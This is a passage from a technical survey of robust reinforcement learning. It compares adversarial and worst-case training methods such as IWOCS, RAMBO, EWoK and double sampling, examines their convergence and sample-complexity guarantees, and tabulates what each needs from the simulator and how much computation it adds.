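| Hopper (2) | 0.87 | 6.34 | 6.52 |
| Hopper (3) | 0.73 | 4.64 | 4.94 |
| HumanoidStandup (2) | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| HumanoidStandup (3) | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| InvertedPendulum (2) | 0.15 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Walker (2) | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Walker (3) | 0.65 | 2.10 | 2.33 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 1.88 | 2.04 |

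The mean of 1.88 depends heavily on the two Hopper tasks. Without them it drops to 1.08, about level with M2TD3. The absolute gain on Hopper is still large. M2TD3's worst-case return was 533 with two uncertain parameters, and a score of 6.34 corresponds to roughly 3,200.

RARL's mean in the same comparison was about 0, but this is weak evidence about the original method because Tanabe and colleagues, who reported the number, tested a modified version. Their adversary chose physical parameters instead of applying forces, and they replaced TRPO with another algorithm.

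On Ant, a four-legged robot, IWOCS did poorly, and with two uncertain parameters its worst-case performance was below that of ordinary TD3. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the parameter ranges are too wide, because they include robots with almost no mass or friction, whose movements are chaotic. IWOCS picks such a robot as the worst case and then trains an ordinary learner on it alone, so the data are nearly useless. This is the same problem of an overly strong adversary, although the adversary in IWOCS does not learn.

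The loop can also stop too early. In six of ten runs on HumanoidStandup with two parameters, the worst-case return rose from about 57,000 to between 69,000 and 75,000. In the other four runs, the search returned the same parameters a second time, and IWOCS stopped with the worst-case return unchanged.

### A learned model made pessimistic

When an engineer has only a fixed dataset, there is no simulator whose forces or parameters an adversary could change, and a model trained on the data has to take its place. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn this model itself into the adversary. They train it to minimise

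$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, V - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\ln P(s', r\,|\,s,a)\big]$$

where V is the value of the current policy inside the model and P(s', r|s,a) is the probability that the model gives to a recorded next state and reward. The second term rewards accurate predictions of the dataset, and the first rewards the model for making the policy do badly. To lower V, the update makes next states with below-average values more likely, using the value estimates that the learner already has.

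One step of the corridor shows how the two terms interact. Suppose this step makes up a share w of the dataset, and the policy visits it d times (counted with discounting) inside the model. The next position is worth 1 and the dead end 0. If the model predicts a slip with probability q, the part of the loss that depends on q is λd(1 − q) − w ln(1 − q), ignoring the discount factor. This is lowest at q = 1 − w/(λd), or at q = 0 if that number is negative. The model therefore predicts slips that are not in the data only when the policy visits the step often enough, relative to its share of the dataset, that λd exceeds w.

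A slip that never occurs in the data is possible here because accuracy on recorded transitions corresponds to KL(data ‖ model), while EWoK's ball uses the reverse order.

RAMBO alternates between updating the two players, as RARL does. The current model generates short sequences of steps starting from states in the dataset, and unmodified SAC trains on a mixture of these and the recorded transitions. The model then gets its adversarial update.

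Rigter and colleagues tested their adversarial method on 12 D4RL datasets of simulated robots. The average score was 68.9, against 57.9 for the same method without the adversarial term and 64.4 for the best earlier method. For that score, they tried three settings per dataset and kept the one that did best in the real simulator, which an engineer with only a dataset can't do. When they chose the settings using the value estimates instead, the average was 65.5. On some datasets, the best setting had no adversarial term.

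RAMBO did badly on six maze datasets, averaging about 11, while the best method without a learned model scored 63. Rigter and colleagues say that methods with learned models may be too aggressive there and run into walls.

Other offline methods train several models and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that these penalties are heuristics without formal guarantees. Its method, ROMB, draws on Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds. RAMBO updates each player as if the other were fixed, whereas in a Stackelberg update the first player's gradient also includes the effect of its move on the other player's best response. Chen and colleagues include ROMB in their library and describe its adversary as an ensemble of learned models.

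Models that predict one step at a time also accumulate errors, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) instead uses a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a whole sequence of states, actions and rewards remains. At each step, the paper's method, AD-RRL, nudges the sequence towards a lower return. This favours sequences in proportion to e^(−c × return) for some constant c, the same exponential weighting that EWoK's resampling applies to single next states.

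The objective is the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. This is equivalent to letting an adversary multiply the probability of any episode by up to 1/α. This limit applies to the whole episode rather than to each step, so the adversary can do more damage at a critical moment.

For example, if the corridor has a slip probability of 0.001 per step, about 9.5% of the episodes that go left end in a slip. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise this to 95%. If it had to change every step equally, it would need a slip probability of about 0.03 per step, thirty times the nominal one, to reach 95%.

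AD-RRL learns online. It runs the current policy in the training environment, updates the diffusion model with the new data, generates low-return sequences and trains the policy on them with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. It does not need adjustable physics or repeated draws from the same state. Foffano and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier robust methods on MuJoCo tasks with changed physical parameters. Because a learned model generates the low-return sequences, some of the transitions the agent trains on may be physically impossible.

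## What does each approach guarantee?

Most of the adversaries in the previous section have not been proven to find the worst case. The regularised update and EWoK both have convergence theorems, but each theorem applies to an idealised version of the procedure that engineers run.

### The regularised update

An error in the value estimates enters the twice regularised update in two places: the average next-state value and the penalty γα_P‖v‖. Suppose every estimate is wrong by at most 1. The average is then wrong by at most 1, but the length ‖v‖ can be wrong by as much as √|S|, where |S| is the number of states. After one update, the error is at most

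$$\gamma\,\big(1 + \alpha_P \sqrt{|S|}\big)$$

The estimates are certain to improve with every sweep only if this number is below 1. Derman and colleagues therefore require

$$\alpha_P < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|S|}}$$

and prove that the update then converges to a single value function from any starting guess. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 states, the radius must stay below about 0.001. The limit depends on how the engineer measures the ball. If the radius limits the sum of absolute errors instead of their Euclidean length, the number of states drops out.

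| Discount factor | States | Largest radius, Euclidean | Largest radius, sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.010 |

These radii are small. In the corridor from the first section, a slip probability of 0.01 changes two transition probabilities by 0.01 each. The change has a Euclidean length of 0.014, about 14 times the limit for 100 states. Convergence also slows as the radius approaches the limit. At half the limit, each sweep multiplies the error by 0.995 instead of 0.99, so halving the error takes about 138 sweeps instead of 69.

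Above the limit, the value estimates can diverge. Suppose every reward is −1, so every policy is worth −100 under every possible transition kernel. With 100 states and a Euclidean radius of 0.005, each sweep multiplies the estimates by about 1.04 and subtracts 1, so they fall without bound. The spread penalty of Kumar, Levy and colleagues avoids this failure because all the values are equal, which makes their spread zero.

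Derman and colleagues also need the update to be *monotone*, which means that raising value estimates never lowers any updated value. They use this to prove that the policy that looks best under the final values is the best one. The penalty can break monotonicity. If the value of a state that the agent can't reach from s goes up, the average next-state value at s stays the same but the penalty grows, so the value of s falls.

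To rule this out, they limit the radius by a minimum over pairs of vectors and say the meaning of this minimum is unclear. It is the smallest transition probability out of the state, so a single impossible transition makes the radius zero. In most environments each state leads to only a few others, so the full theorem allows no uncertainty about transitions. The 5×5 grid in their own experiments is such an environment, but the update still converged there because convergence requires only the limit in the table.

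Both conditions come from the simplified formula, which lets probabilities become negative. The exact robust update takes its minimum over valid probability distributions. It is monotone and shrinks errors by a factor of γ per sweep at any radius, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) recall in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that uses the exact formula for total variation or KL divergence has the same guarantee, provided it is tabular and knows the nominal kernel.

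### EWoK's kernel updates

Wang and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of EWoK. It starts from the nominal kernel and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the exact value function of a fixed policy under the current kernel.
2. Build a new kernel by tilting the nominal probabilities toward next states with low values. For each state-action pair, choose the temperature κ that makes the KL divergence equal to the radius β.

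Their Theorem 3.5 gives the error after n rounds:

$$\max_s \big|v_n(s) - v_{\text{robust}}(s)\big| \;\le\; \gamma^n\, \max_s \big|v_0(s) - v_{\text{robust}}(s)\big|$$

With γ = 0.99, this guarantees that the error falls to 1% of its starting value within 459 rounds. With γ = 0.8, the value used in Cliff Walking, 21 rounds are enough. The procedure usually needs far fewer rounds, because it amounts to policy iteration with the adversary as the decision-maker, and policy iteration tends to finish well within such bounds.

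The proof has three steps:

1. **The values never rise.** The new kernel minimises the average of the current values one step ahead, and the old kernel was among the candidates. One Bellman update under the new kernel therefore lowers the current values or leaves them unchanged. Repeating the update leads to the new kernel's own values, so these are no higher than the old ones.
2. **The new values are at most one robust update of the old ones.** The new value of a state is its reward plus γ times the average of the *new* values under the new kernel. By step 1, replacing the new values with the old ones can only raise this. The result is exactly the robust Bellman update of the old values, because the new kernel is the minimiser.
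3. **The robust update closes the gap.** It brings the old values closer to the robust values by a factor of γ. The new values can't drop below the robust values either, because the new kernel belongs to the uncertainty set.

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues run differs from the one in the theorem:

| | Theorem 3.5 | EWoK in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fixed | Changes throughout training |
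| Values | Exact for the current kernel | A learner's running estimate |
| Temperature | Recomputed from the radius for every pair in every round | One fixed number |
| Next states | Drawn from the tilted kernel | Chosen from N nominal draws, which makes the adversary milder |

### A fixed temperature breaks the proof

Steps 1 and 2 of the proof work because the adversary minimises over the same set of kernels in every round. If the values of the next states go up, the lowest average over a fixed set can't go down. With a fixed temperature, this is no longer true.

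Raising the value of a next state can lower the value of the action that leads to it. Suppose the three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and κ = 2. The tilted average is 0.93. If the best state's value rises to 11, the tilt makes that state less likely, and the average falls to 0.81. These numbers are a new calculation, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss this case.

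| | Best state worth 10 | Best state worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average with κ fixed at 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| KL divergence from the nominal probabilities | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| Average with the radius fixed at 1.70 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

With a fixed temperature, the adversary's budget grows when the values spread out, and in this example the larger budget lowers the average by more than the better state raises it. With a fixed radius, the adversary would raise κ to about 2.11, and the average would rise as it should.

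Raising the value of a next state lowers the tilted average whenever that value exceeds the average by more than κ. With κ = 5, the example is close to this threshold, and the same change lowers the average only from 5.13 to 5.11. In Cliff Walking, κ was 0.4 and the goal was worth 100, so neighbouring cells near the goal differed in value by roughly 20, far more than κ.

A fixed temperature can also make errors grow. With κ = 2, changing the three values from 10, 6 and 0 to 9, 5 and 1 raises the average from 0.93 to 2.51. Each value changes by only 1, but the average changes by 1.57, which is still more than 1 after multiplying by a discount factor of 0.99.

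Theorem 3.5 therefore does not cover EWoK, but EWoK may still work in practice. In Cliff Walking, it learned a policy close to the robust one. The guarantee does hold with a fixed temperature in the regularised robust problem from the fourth section, where the return increases by κ times the KL divergence. The value of the next step is then the threshold ω, which rises from 4.33 to 4.36 when the best state improves and never changes by more than the state values do.

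### Does training on the worst-case kernel give a robust policy?

Wang and colleagues define a worst-case kernel for a policy as any kernel in the set that gives the policy its lowest return. They state that training under such a kernel produces a robust policy. A choice between two actions is enough to test this claim.

Suppose action A is worth 8 under the nominal kernel and 5 in the worst case, while action B is worth 7 and 2. A is the robust choice because it guarantees at least 5. The return of a policy that always picks A doesn't depend on what would happen after B, so a kernel that makes only A's transitions adversarial already gives the lowest possible return and fits the definition.

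| Which transitions are adversarial | Value of A | Value of B | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | A |
| Only A's | 5 | 7 | B |
| Only B's | 8 | 2 | A |
| Both | 5 | 2 | A |

If only action A's transitions are adversarial during training, an ordinary learner switches to action B. The worst-case kernel for B then makes B's transitions adversarial. If it also returns A's transitions to nominal, the learner switches back to A, and training cycles. If both actions' transitions are adversarial, the learner keeps A.

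The claim therefore holds only if the kernel is adversarial for every action, including those the policy avoids. The formula in Theorem 3.2 of the EWoK paper gives such a kernel because it tilts the transitions of every state-action pair. The EWoK algorithm also resamples the next state after any action the agent tries, including exploratory ones. However, its value estimates for rarely visited states may be out of date and lead it to keep the wrong sample.

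A trained adversary is more likely to cycle. In RARL, the adversary gets no training data from states that the agent avoids, so its forces there can stay harmless and make those states look safe. IWOCS, the incremental worst-case search of Zouitine and colleagues, avoids the cycle by keeping earlier kernels. After the three kernels in the top rows of the table, the lowest value found is 5 for A and 2 for B, so IWOCS picks A and stops.

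When the kernel is adversarial for every pair, the proof of Theorem 3.5 also extends to a learner that finds the best policy for the current kernel in each round instead of evaluating a fixed policy. By the same three steps, the gap between the values and the best achievable robust value shrinks by a factor of γ per round. Wang and colleagues do not state this version. Like the original, it requires exact values and a temperature recomputed from the radius.

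### Saddle points

In the table, the agent can guarantee itself 5 by picking A. By making both actions adversarial, the adversary can hold any agent to 5, even one that knows the kernel before it chooses. When these two numbers agree, the problem has a *saddle point*:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_P(\pi) \;=\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_\pi J_P(\pi)$$

On the left, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds, while on the right the adversary commits to a kernel and the agent responds. Zouitine and colleagues cite a result from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's paper that the two sides are equal when the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair. The right-hand side makes environment-side training possible because it consists of ordinary problems, each with one fixed kernel.

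Without rectangularity, the two sides can differ. In the room with two doors from the previous section, an agent that knows the kernel always finds the reward, so the right-hand side is 1. An agent that doesn't know it can do no better than choose a door at random, so the left-hand side is 0.5. A rectangular set would also contain a kernel with no reward behind either door, which would make the adversary stronger and both sides 0.

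The saddle point also gives IWOCS a test for optimality. For a rectangular set, the values that IWOCS predicts are never below the best robust values, so no policy's worst-case return can exceed the prediction. If a policy's return under its worst kernel equals the prediction, the policy is optimal from the starting state. The test can be wrong if the search misses the worst kernel.

An ordinary learner that trains against the saddle-point kernel does not always find a robust policy. In an s-rectangular uncertainty set, such as RARL's, the adversary can divide one budget among the actions in a state. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the adversary can take away 4 in total. A policy that always picks the same action is worth 6 in the worst case, and one that picks each half the time is worth 8. At the saddle point the adversary takes 2 from each action, so both are worth 8. An ordinary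 learner trained against this kernel may therefore settle on one of them, and that policy has a worst case of 6.

### Fixed and changing kernels

A *static* adversary must keep the same transition probabilities throughout, while a *dynamic* one may change them at every visit to a state. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the two do equal harm to a policy that uses only the current state.

Once the agent commits to a stationary policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which some fixed rule is always optimal. The adversary therefore gains nothing by changing the transition kernel over time. Iyengar proved this in 2005, and Zouitine and colleagues rely on it when they replace the changing adversary with a sequence of fixed simulators.

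An agent with memory may adapt to a static kernel, but the saddle point limits how much this improves the guarantee. When both actions in the example are adversarial, no agent can earn more than 5, however much it remembers. Memory can still raise the return under milder kernels, and it can raise the guarantee if the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

The dynamic adversary can do at least as much harm as the static one for any policy. If the simulator's error stays constant and the uncertainty set contains the real kernel, the robust value from the Bellman update is therefore a lower bound on the policy's real value, though it may be a very loose one.

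### How much data a robust learner needs

The results so far assume that the learner knows the nominal kernel or can compute exact values. For a learner with only samples, the *sample complexity* is the number of transitions it needs to come within ε of the best robust value with high probability. The formulas below omit constant and logarithmic factors and assume rewards between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

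In the simplest setting, a simulator returns a next state for any state-action pair on request. With |A| actions, an ordinary learner needs about |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Chi and colleagues report that the best possible number for a total-variation ball of radius σ is

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The robust learner never needs more data than an ordinary learner, and with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it needs a tenth as much. The adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step, so events far in the future matter less and values take less data to estimate. At these settings, the gap in value between the best and worst states can be as large as 100 in the ordinary problem but is at most about 9 in the robust one. However, the learner achieves this data saving by estimating and storing the whole transition kernel.

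Jiao and Li prove a guarantee for their Q-learning method, which does not store the kernel. From a single stream of experience, it needs about

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3 \max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

transitions. Here μ_min is the share of the data that comes from the rarest state-action pair, and t_mix is roughly the number of steps before the data no longer depend on where the agent started. With 1,000 pairs, μ_min is at most 0.001. The first term is then 1/(1 − γ) times the best possible number, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning pays the same extra factor, and Jiao and Li believe that the robust version can't avoid it either.

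The theorem assumes that the data keep covering every state-action pair. That assumption fails in the corridor because the agent never leaves the dead end, so the engineer would have to restart the agent at the fork after each episode.

The guarantees are different for KL balls. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) study a learner that draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, estimates the nominal kernel from them and then runs robust value iteration with the KL formula. They prove upper bounds for this method and lower bounds that apply to every method. The number of samples needed depends on the radius β and on p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal kernel.

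If the radius β is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, a robust learner needs as many samples as an ordinary one. With γ = 0.99, this requires β below 0.0001.

At larger radii, the learner needs more data than an ordinary one. With the radius of 0.340 and the rarest next state's probability of 0.1 from the three-state example, and again with γ = 0.99, the lower bound on the data needed is about 48 times the ordinary amount and the upper bound about 71 times. This comparison is rough because the bounds omit constants, and the lower bound holds only for small ε, here below about 0.02. KL balls are harder because the adversary can make a rare next state several times more likely, as when 0.1 became 0.39. This multiplies any error in the learner's estimate of the rare probability.

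When β reaches ln(1/p_min), the problem becomes easy again. The adversary can then put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal kernel can produce, so the agent has to plan for the worst reachable path. The learner therefore needs to know only which next states are possible, not how likely they are, and can find this out with about |S||A|/p_min samples, regardless of ε. In the three-state example, the switch happens at a radius of 2.30, and 44 draws give a 99% chance of seeing the rarest next state. Once the learner has seen every possible next state, the only error left in its robust values comes from running a finite number of sweeps.

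| Setting, with γ = 0.99 | Samples compared with an ordinary learner |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, best possible | 1 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1, best possible | 0.1 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1, Jiao and Li's method with a simulator | 10 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100 |
| KL, β = 0.34, p_min = 0.1 | Roughly 50 to 70 |
| KL, β ≥ 2.30, p_min = 0.1 | About 10 per pair, whatever the accuracy |

These numbers describe the hardest problems of a given size, and a typical problem may need far less data. They also measure only how much data a learner needs to solve the robust problem. With a KL radius of 2.30, the learner needs very little data, but the resulting policy is optimised for the worst possible outcome at every step.

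Neither bound covers EWoK, whose learner trains on resampled transitions from a kernel that changes with its value estimates. Wang and colleagues' EWoK paper contains no sample-complexity result.

### Sets that are not rectangular

Engineers often want a set in which large errors can't occur everywhere at once. In the corridor, suppose the squares of the slip probabilities at all 100 steps may add up to at most 0.01². The worst case is then a slip probability of 0.001 at every step, which makes going left worth 1.01 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.91. The smallest rectangular set that contains all these kernels allows a slip probability of 0.01 at every step, which lowers the worst-case value of going left to 0.37.

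*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by comparing volumes. A set with one shared budget is like a ball, and the rectangular set around it is like a cube. The ball fills 52% of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Most of the cube lies near its corners, where the errors are large in every state at once, and the adversary looks for these corners.

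Without rectangularity, the learner can no longer use the robust Bellman update to work out the worst case one state at a time, and the general problem is NP-hard. Kumar and colleagues argue that the hardness proof requires uncertainty sets with many separate constraints and does not apply to a ball with a single budget.

They divide the problem by first fixing how the adversary shares out its budget. Let b(s,a) be the part that it spends on each pair. For each choice of b, the set is rectangular, and the worst-case kernel is again a rank-one change to the nominal one. The worst case over the whole ball is then the worst over all ways to share the budget:

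$$J_{\text{robust}} = J - \gamma\,\max_{b,\,k}\ \frac{\langle k, v\rangle\,\langle d, b\rangle}{1 + \gamma\,\langle k, v_b\rangle}$$

Here J, v and d are the policy's return, value function and discounted visit counts in the nominal environment. The vector k, which has norm at most 1 and entries that sum to zero, sets which next states lose probability and which gain it. The term v_b is the value function the policy would have if b were the reward. The numerator is large when the adversary uses its budget on state-action pairs the agent visits often and takes probability from high-value states.

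The formula uses only the nominal kernel, but the learner still has to search over b and k together. Kumar and colleagues develop a search algorithm that clearly outperforms brute force in their experiments. Like the earlier norm-ball results, their result assumes the radius is small enough to keep every probability valid.

The formula evaluates a fixed policy but doesn't improve it. A policy-gradient method can find the best robust policy in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, but only if it is given a nearly exact worst-case kernel at every step. EWoK's theorem doesn't help here, because its proof requires the worst kernel one step ahead to also be the worst over whole episodes, which is true only for rectangular sets.

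### Neural networks and kernels outside the set

All these convergence and sample-complexity theorems apply to tables of values or exact calculations. Updating a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for many others, which can undo the steady improvement the proofs rely on. No result here guarantees how a deep policy will perform, even for transition kernels inside its uncertainty set.

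The theorems give no bound for transition kernels outside the uncertainty set, even for an exactly optimal policy. This matters most for KL balls, because a ball of any radius excludes a heavier pole or a longer leg if the change leads to next states the simulator never produces.

Engineers can still test a finished policy by searching for kernels that make it fail, as IWOCS does in each round. If the search finds a kernel with a low return, the policy's true worst case is at least that bad. If it finds no such kernel, it may have missed one.

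## What does each approach cost, and which learning algorithms can use it?

An engineer can use a method only if the simulator and the learning algorithm support it, so the table compares the families of methods on both counts. In *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed two of them, double sampling and the weight penalty, for problems with too many states to list.

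| Method | Needs from the simulator | Adds to the learner | Extra computation | Base learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-ball penalty | Ordinary transitions | A penalty that depends on the values of all states | About 3 times as long per learning step on small control tasks | Q-learning, with tables and neural networks |
| R-contamination | Ordinary transitions | The lowest value of any state | A search for that value | Q-learning, TDC (a value-learning method) |
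| KL formula with a dual network | Only a fixed dataset | A network for λ and a model of next states | 2 to 2.5 times SAC's training time | SAC |
| Double sampling | Two next states from the same state and action | A changed target | Training time similar to PPO's | PPO |
| Weight penalty | Ordinary transitions | A penalty on the value network's weights | Training time similar to PPO's | PPO |
| Total-variation resampling in the target | One stream of transitions | A few stored numbers per state-action pair | Very little | Q-learning with a table |
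| EWoK | 5 to 15 next states from the same state and action | Nothing, but it uses the learner's value estimates | Up to 25% more training time | Q-learning, double DQN (a DQN variant), PPO, SAC, TD3 |
| Adversary that applies forces | Outside forces on the robot | A second learner | Training for the second agent | TRPO, SAC |
| Domain randomisation | Adjustable physics | Nothing | Almost none | Double DQN, PPO and others |
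| Search for the worst physical parameters | Adjustable physics | An extra input, or several stored value networks | Repeated searches, sometimes several training runs | TD3, SAC |
| Learned pessimistic model | A fixed dataset or ordinary transitions | A model of the environment | Training for the model | SAC, A2C |

The simulator access a method needs does not depend only on where the method adds robustness. Double sampling, for example, changes the learning target but needs the same kind of access as EWoK.

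### Penalties that need every state

The twice regularised update subtracts a multiple of ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of v(s)² over every state. This sum has 25 terms on a 5×5 grid, but far too many to compute for the simulated walker in the EWoK experiments. Each of the walker's observations consists of 24 numbers, so dividing each number into only ten levels gives 10²⁴ states, and without that division there are infinitely many. The corrected penalty of Kumar, Levy and colleagues has the same problem, since it needs the mean, the median, or the highest and lowest values over all states, depending on the norm. R-contamination also needs the lowest value over all states.

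A neural network can estimate the value of any single state, so one shortcut is to compute the penalty from a batch of states that the agent has visited. If one in 1,000 visited states has the lowest value, a batch of 64 includes such a state only 6% of the time, and a batch of 1,024 includes one 64% of the time. The estimated gap between the best and worst values therefore varies from batch to batch and is usually too small. Using visited states usefully excludes states that the agent could never reach, but it also leaves out dangerous states that the agent rarely reaches in the nominal simulator and that a robust policy needs to prepare for.

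More data may reduce error only slowly. For a robust actor-critic method with neural networks, Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the value network's squared error that shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of samples and d is the dimension. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many samples if d is 2 and about 8,000 times as many if d is 24. The error of real networks may be much smaller than the bound.

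A KL ball avoids the sum over all states, but it needs a separate λ for each state-action pair, which distributionally robust SAC gets from a neural network. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains a second, "pessimistic" agent to find bad next states, for an uncertainty set in which the adversary can move the agent to neighbouring states. At each step, the ordinary and pessimistic agents act from the same state. The pessimistic agent tries to maximise the total cost, and the state it reaches is used instead of searching the neighbours. Training continues from the ordinary agent's next state. The method therefore needs a second learner and a simulator that can run two actions from one state.

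### Uncertainty sets designed for neural networks

Zhou and colleagues start from a worst-case estimate that is easy to compute and define the uncertainty set to match it. In *double sampling*, the simulator draws two next states, s₁ and s₂, from the same state and action. Choosing either one with equal probability would reproduce the nominal kernel. The adversary may shift these probabilities by up to δ, so the learner's target is

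$$r + \gamma\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(s_1)+v(s_2)\big) - \delta\,\big|v(s_1)-v(s_2)\big|\Big]$$

Zhou and colleagues used δ = 1/6, which gives the lower-valued state a weight of 2/3. In the three-state example with values 10, 6 and 0, the average over all possible pairs is 7.74, compared with a nominal average of 8.2. The target is unbiased because the set contains exactly the kernels this procedure can produce, whereas the KL formula is biased when the learner has only a few samples.

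EWoK with two draws also favours the lower-valued state, and does so more strongly when the gap between the values is larger. With κ = 5, it keeps the lower-valued state 88% of the time if the gap is 10 and 55% of the time if the gap is 1. Double sampling uses the same weights for every gap, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change them. EWoK continues the episode from the state it kept, whereas double sampling continues from either state with equal probability, so its agent visits states as often as it would in the nominal simulator.

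In a deterministic simulator, both draws are identical, so the penalty is zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore added random noise of up to 0.005 in either direction to the actions.

Their second set also works in deterministic simulators and needs only one next state. Suppose the value function is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as v(s) = w₁ + w₂ × height + w₃ × speed. The set contains every kernel that shifts the average features of the next state by a vector of length at most δ. The worst shift lowers the average value by δ times the length of the vector (w₂, w₃). If these weights are 4 and 3 and δ is 0.01, the value drops by 0.05. The constant w₁ doesn't affect the drop because it is the same in every state. For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues penalise the size of all the weights except the final bias term.

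This *weight penalty* takes little compute, but it is the same for every state and action. Like the norm-ball penalty with equal radii, it can't change the policy in a task that never ends. It was also very small in the experiments, where δ was 0.00001. Even if the network's weights had a norm of 100, the penalty would be only about 0.001 per step. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from side effects, such as a stronger incentive to end an episode early or a change in how the network trains. Zhou and colleagues think the regularisation may improve training, because their method sometimes beat PPO even in the unchanged simulator.

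Both targets fit into the same algorithm, *robust natural actor-critic*, which repeats two steps:

1. The *critic*, the part of the learner that estimates values, fits its value function to the robust targets.
2. The *actor*, the part that chooses actions, uses those values to improve the policy. A KL term keeps the new policy close to the old one.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best robust policy, up to the error in approximating the values and the policy, when value functions are weighted sums of fixed features. For double sampling with γ = 0.99, the proof covers δ below about 0.005, and their experiments used a δ 33 times as large. The method may still converge at larger δ, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also show that, for KL balls and similar sets, no radius is small enough to guarantee the corresponding condition in every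 simulator.

The practical version uses neural networks and PPO. Zhou and colleagues tested it in a simulated navigation task for a small wheeled robot, where noise during testing constantly pushed the steering to one side. The robot reached the target in every run with either double sampling or the weight penalty, compared with 9% of runs with domain randomisation and none with PPO.

### One penalty, several derivations

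A penalty that works in one kind of update may have no effect in another. For uncertain rewards, the value update subtracts α_r‖π(·|s)‖ from the value of state s. A policy-gradient learner needs the derivative of this penalty. Derman and colleagues show that the learner must subtract α_r π(a|s)/‖π(·|s)‖ from the value of each action.

Suppose α_r is 0.1 and the agent picks one action 90% of the time and another 10%. The value update subtracts 0.091 from the state's value, while the policy gradient subtracts 0.099 from the first action's value and 0.011 from the second's. Using the value update's penalty in the policy gradient would subtract 0.091 from both action values, so the penalty would not affect the choice between them.

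The policy gradient is harder to derive when transitions are uncertain, because the penalty depends on the value function, which changes with the policy. Derman and colleagues leave this case open. Kumar, Derman and colleagues later derived a gradient for norm-ball uncertainty sets, using the rank-one form of the worst-case transition kernel. For R-contamination, Wang and Zou present a Q-learning algorithm for tables and a TDC algorithm for value functions too large for a table. They published a policy-gradient method separately in 2022.

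The same happens when the goal is to maximise the average reward per step rather than the discounted return. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its Q-learning and actor-critic methods separately. The actor-critic method first learns the robust value of each state and then uses it to reconstruct Q. Learning Q directly would need an extra assumption about how the agent moves between state-action pairs.

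Actor-critic methods require less new work, because an engineer can replace the critic and keep most of the rest. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) separates value estimation from the policy update, so an engineer can use an existing robust critic for norm balls or for Zhou and colleagues' feature-based set. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) uses the weight penalty in tasks where the policy must also keep certain costs within limits. Its learner estimates state values with the penalty, then fits Q to them by regression.

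A robust critic does not provide the state-visitation correction described in the second section. Zhou and colleagues' PPO version trains its actor on nominal data without this correction.

### Drawing several next states from one state

With a simulator that can save and restore its state, EWoK's repeated draws work as follows:

1. Save the complete state, including velocities and any hidden variables that affect what happens next.
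2. Run the action and record the next state.
3. Restore the saved state and repeat until there are N next states.
4. Choose one of them and set the simulator to it.

Restoring the state must not reset the random-number generator, or all N draws will be the same. Zhou and colleagues report that all MuJoCo environments allow this kind of access.

A physical robot can't return to exactly the same position and velocity to try an action again. Even if it could, it would then have to move to the state that EWoK chose. Logged data has a similar problem when states are continuous. The same state almost never appears twice, so the data usually has only one next state for each state and action.

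Some learner-side methods also need a simulator that can start from any state-action pair on request. Jiao and Li point out that an earlier Q-learning method for KL balls does, because it saves memory by drawing a large batch of next states for one pair at a time. Methods that store an estimate of the whole kernel use far more memory. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, the kernel has a billion entries, compared with 100,000 for a table of Q-values. Jiao and Li's own method avoids both problems, but it works only for total variation and a table of values.

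### Running times

Wang and colleagues report the following settings and training times for EWoK, with each run on a single GPU:

| Task | Base learner | Draws N | Temperature κ | Time without EWoK | Time with EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
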